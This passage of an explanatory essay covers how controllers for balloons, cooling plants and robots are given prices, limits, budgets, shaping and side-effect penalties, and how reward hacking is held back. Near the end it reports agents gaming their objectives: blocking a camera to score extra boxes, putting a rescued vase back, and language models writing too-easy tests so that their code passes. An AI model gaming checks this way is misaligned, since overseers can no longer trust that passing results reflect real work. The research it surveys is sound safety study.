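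Both descriptions could be right, because whether flying near the edge is sensible or reckless depends on how good the forecast is. A controller trained on one set of winds may not have learned to tell the difference.

A designer can also price scarcity instead of use. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, wrote a controller that learns nothing in advance. It plans a route through the forecast winds and replans as the balloon drifts. At each step the planner adds the squared distance from the station, in kilometres, to

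$$2500\,\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(100\,(b-0.1)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $b$ is the battery's charge as a fraction of full and σ is a curve that climbs steeply from 0 to 1. At 20 percent charge this term is negligible. At 12 percent it costs as much as being 17 kilometres off station, at 10 percent as much as 35 kilometres, and at 8 percent as much as 47. The planner can use power freely until the battery is nearly low and then has a strong reason to stop.

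In Google's simulator, this planner kept balloons in range 24 percent longer than Loon's learned controller, or 1.8 extra hours a day, but it needed more computing during the flight. Nobody has reported flying it. The result still weakens the case for learning by trial and error on this task, because earlier tests compared the learned controller mostly with hand-written rules.

### Limits on what a controller may do

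Loon supplemented the price with a safety layer around the neural network, according to Candido. In the simulator's version, when the battery falls below 2.5 percent, the layer keeps the pump off until the charge is back above 5 percent, even if the controller selects a descent. The simulator's documentation warns that a balloon can still run out of power in extreme conditions, because the communications equipment keeps drawing on the battery while pumping is blocked.

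Latex balloons need stricter limits because they rise by dropping sand and sink by venting helium, and neither can be replaced in flight. Saunders, Prenevost and colleagues (2023) built limits on both into the simulated task in *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning*.

The longest record of such limits on working equipment comes from data centre cooling. In 2016 Richard Evans and Jim Gao of DeepMind and Google reported that a learned system had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40 percent. At first the system only made recommendations, which human operators carried out. In 2018, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Chris Gamble and Gao described a version that controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations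 of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination within its safety limits that it predicted would use the least energy. The building's control system then checked the choice against a second set of limits, and operators could take back control at any time.

The energy savings grew from about 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. The engineers had restricted the system to a narrower range than the machinery could handle, and acknowledged that this gave up some savings for reliability.

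One of the operators was surprised to see the system use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Cold outside air is a free resource that the operators had not been using fully. The system was running on real equipment, and this behaviour was wanted. The savings are Google's measurements, while the account of the winter behaviour is one operator's impression. The example also illustrates why limits on results can be better than a list of approved methods. A rule that fixed the water at its usual temperature would have prevented the system from using the cold weather this way, as well as preventing any dangerous settings.

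Other buildings have seen smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites where DeepMind and Google worked with the building-equipment company Trane. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 to 21 percent at a working data centre, over 2,000 hours of trials that broke no safety or operating limits. All of these percentages depend on estimates of how much energy the old controls would have used in the same weather with the same computers running, so they aren't directly comparable.

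Limits constrain only the effects that designers thought to include. For example, many cooling systems can save electricity by evaporating more water. A controller rewarded for saving electricity, and constrained only to keep temperatures within a range, can earn more reward by doing this, even in a town that is short of water. Meta measured both energy and water use in a pilot it described in 2024, where a learned controller cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average.

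Removing an action altogether is the bluntest limit. It suits equipment that the task does not need, so it would have been a poor fix for the misuse of coils at TCV.

### A budget instead of a price

Suppose the owner of a data centre can say how much water it may use but has no idea what a litre is worth in electricity. Constrained optimisation lets the designers write down the budget directly:

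$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected cost, counted separately from the reward, and $d$ is the most the owner will accept. A common training method turns the budget back into a price, λ (lambda), and maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The designers choose the limit $d$, and the program adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. It raises λ while the policy is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the policy is under.

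In an invented example, dry cooling uses 100 kilowatt-hours an hour and no water, while wet cooling uses 70 kilowatt-hours and 50 litres. The water budget averages 20 litres an hour. The policy that uses the least energy within this budget runs wet cooling 40 percent of the time, averaging 20 litres and 88 kilowatt-hours an hour. No fixed price on water reliably produces this mix. Wet cooling is always better if the price is below 0.6 kilowatt-hours a litre, and dry cooling is always better if it is above. At exactly 0.6 the two tie, so every mix scores equally.

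An action budget also works over long horizons. A rule that lets the solar machine move its panel only once limits it just as much at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

But the example's policy uses 50 litres in some hours, well over the average. That might be fine for a reservoir but disastrous for a pipe that can carry only 30 litres an hour. For a pipe, or for the force on a tokamak's supports, the limit has to apply at every moment. The policy can also exceed the budget during training, before the right λ is found. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that keeps the policy within the limit, or close to it, at each update, and tested it on simulated robots. On a physical machine, exceeding the limit even once may be unacceptable, so engineers generally train the policy elsewhere or keep a separate safety layer running.

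The cooling trials are the clearest hardware tests of this idea. Luo and colleagues' controller had to keep its own settings within limits, which is easy to enforce. It also had to keep the resulting readings within limits, which it could do only as reliably as it could predict them.

Loon combined a power budget with a penalty for using power. The team required a new controller to use no more power on average than StationSeeker, trained it with the penalty in its reward, and then checked whether it met the requirement.

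### Why shaping cannot change the incentive

It is tempting to use reward shaping, the extra rewards that designers add for progress, to discourage hoarding or encourage thrift. Whether it can do so depends on the form of the extra reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied extra rewards of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

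where Φ (phi), the potential, is any number the designer attaches to each state. A move to a state with higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a move back down costs one. Over a long run the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting state's potential is left, and no action can change where the controller started. The value of every action available in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

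For example, if the can-collecting robot's potential is 5 when its battery is high and 0 when it is low, recharging at γ = 0.2 earns an immediate bonus of 1. The shaping also lowers the value of the high-battery state by 5, which is a loss of exactly 1 after discounting and cancels the bonus. Recharging is still worth about 0.5 and waiting about 0.6, so the robot should still wait in the corridor. A plain bonus of 1 for every recharge, without the matching loss, would make recharging the better choice.

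Potential-based shaping can neither create nor remove an incentive to gather resources. If the original reward makes it worthwhile to seize a charger or block a ramp, the shaped reward does too. But shaping can change whether training finds the best policy, and how soon. A reward may look harmless because the robot has never come across its charger. With shaping, the robot might find the charger, and training may then start to produce resource-seeking behaviour.

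In trials that end, the guarantee holds only if the final state has a potential of zero. Otherwise the terms no longer cancel, which rewards the controller for ending the trial early or prolonging it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. In their example, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. Designers of physical robots routinely use shaping, but often without the formula that guarantees the best policy stays the same.

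### Charging for changes nobody mentioned

Side-effect penalties are an attempt to avoid having to name each thing that matters, as prices and limits require. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test for side effects. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 at each step, and a box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. A longer route lets the agent push the box sideways and keep it movable. The reward has no term for the box, but a separate score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is stuck in a corner. Leike and colleagues report that two standard learning methods optimised the visible reward well but did poorly on the hidden scores in tests of this kind.

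Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), charges the agent for putting states out of reach:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(R(s', y) - R(s, y),\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had behaved differently. $R(s, y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $s$ to state $y$, and $N$ is the number of states. The program subtracts β times this penalty from the reward.

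Suppose a box can be in three places, and the penalty counts only whether the agent can still move it to each one. If the agent leaves the box movable, all three places remain reachable and the penalty is 0. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can no longer move it to the other two places, so the penalty is two-thirds. If the short route saves two steps, the agent takes the longer route only when β is above 3.

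Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, asks instead how an action changes the agent's ability to do other jobs. The designers pick some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent's new reward is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

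$Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get on auxiliary job $i$ after taking action $a$, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

The bars matter most for resources. Relative reachability counts only losses, so an agent that gains options pays nothing. Attainable utility preservation charges for gains as well. In this invented case, the two auxiliary jobs are putting the box back where it started and visiting a distant room:

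| Action | Return on box job | Return on room job | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Push box into corner | 0 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Recharge | 10 | 8 | 0.29 |

An agent that gathers energy or locks up equipment is therefore penalised even if nobody thought to set a penalty for that resource. But a robot is also penalised for going to its charger, which its owners want it to do.

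λ must be large enough to stop the can-collecting robot from pushing the box, but small enough that the robot still recharges. If pushing the box saves 2 points, λ must exceed 2.8 to deter it. With the robot's earlier parameters and γ = 0.9, recharging stops being worthwhile when the penalty on each recharge exceeds about 1.6, which happens when λ exceeds about 5.7, assuming no other action incurs a penalty. Between the two values of λ, the robot leaves the box alone and still recharges. Above 5.7, its best policy on low charge is to keep searching for cans, although half of those searches drain the battery. If pushing the box saved 5 points, λ would have to exceed 7, and no setting would protect both the box and the battery.

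Choosing the baseline, the state against which side effects are measured, is just as difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can be penalised for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who is about to eat it, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another test, the agent earns reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Leike and colleagues had warned about this sort of behaviour a year earlier.

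Both methods can instead compare each action with doing nothing for one step from the present state. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so putting it back would incur a penalty. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both failures in the tests.

These environments are small enough for a program to list every state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a more complex one in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a game called SafeLife in which patterns of cells grow and interact. The agent needed only one randomly generated auxiliary reward to finish its tasks with many fewer side effects, though it performed somewhat worse. This is encouraging because nobody had told the agent which patterns mattered.

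Apparently no one has published a trial of either penalty on a physical machine, and choosing a baseline would be a serious obstacle. A game character can safely do nothing, but if a tokamak controller sends no commands, the plasma hits the wall. A car travelling at 30 metres a second has no neutral action either. Engineers would have to use a substitute baseline, such as what the old controller would have done, and the penalty would then discourage departures from the old controller's behaviour, whether that behaviour was good or bad.

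### Holding the optimiser back

Because the reward will be wrong somewhere, the remaining remedies reduce how far training can exploit its errors. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. A proxy reward is useful if it rises and falls with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earned.

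The correlation, $r$, holds only in familiar situations. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus an unrelated remainder, and the remainder can grow only as the new policy spends its time in different places. This gives a guarantee:

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

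The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² rises to 9 with the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.375, and an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

Training therefore subtracts a penalty for χ² from the proxy reward. It is more common, especially with language models, to penalise a policy for choosing different actions from the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because nearly normal actions can lead to very unusual states. A car that brakes slightly harder than a normal driver at every step ends up stopped on the ramp, where normal drivers almost never are. The researchers tested their method on the traffic simulation in which larger networks had blocked the ramp, on simulated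 epidemic policy and insulin dosing, and on a language model. Penalising unusual states generally produced more true reward than penalising unusual actions.

A strong penalty also blocks useful behaviour that nobody expected. Google's cooling system produced colder water than the operators normally did, and a penalty for unfamiliar states would have discouraged this. The method needs a decent reference policy. Many physical machines already have one in their old controller, so the method fits hardware more naturally than side-effect penalties do, but the published tests are in software. Someone also has to decide how strong the penalty should be, which is hard without some way to measure the true reward.

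Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, to target plans that need several steps. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who judges in advance whether the action seems good in the long run.

When its charge is low, the can-collecting robot would earn an immediate reward of 0.5 by waiting, nothing by recharging, and −0.5 on average by searching. If it counted only immediate reward, it would wait. If the overseer gives recharging an approval score of 0.6, the robot recharges, because 0.6 is more than it would earn by waiting. It has no such reason to wedge a door open unless the overseer understands why that would help and approves.

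One experiment closely resembles environment reshaping. A simulated agent is supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera's view with one box so that it could push in others and collect more reward. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and left the camera alone. Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models to write tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, a model learned to write tests that were too easy, because its program could then pass them more easily. MONA avoided this.

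It does so by giving up any plan whose value the overseer can't see. If nobody at Loon had understood why a balloon should sink in the afternoon, they would not have approved the move, and it would have gone unrewarded. The problem can also return if the overseer approves actions after seeing how well they turned out, because the score then reflects later reward. The method does not protect against a single action that immediately fools the overseer.

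There seems to be no published hardware trial of MONA. A person could plausibly approve a balloon's next move or a cooling plant's settings for the next five minutes. The fusion controller acts far too fast for human approval, so another program would have to oversee it, and the designers would then also have to get right that program's measure of a good long-term action, which is itself a proxy.
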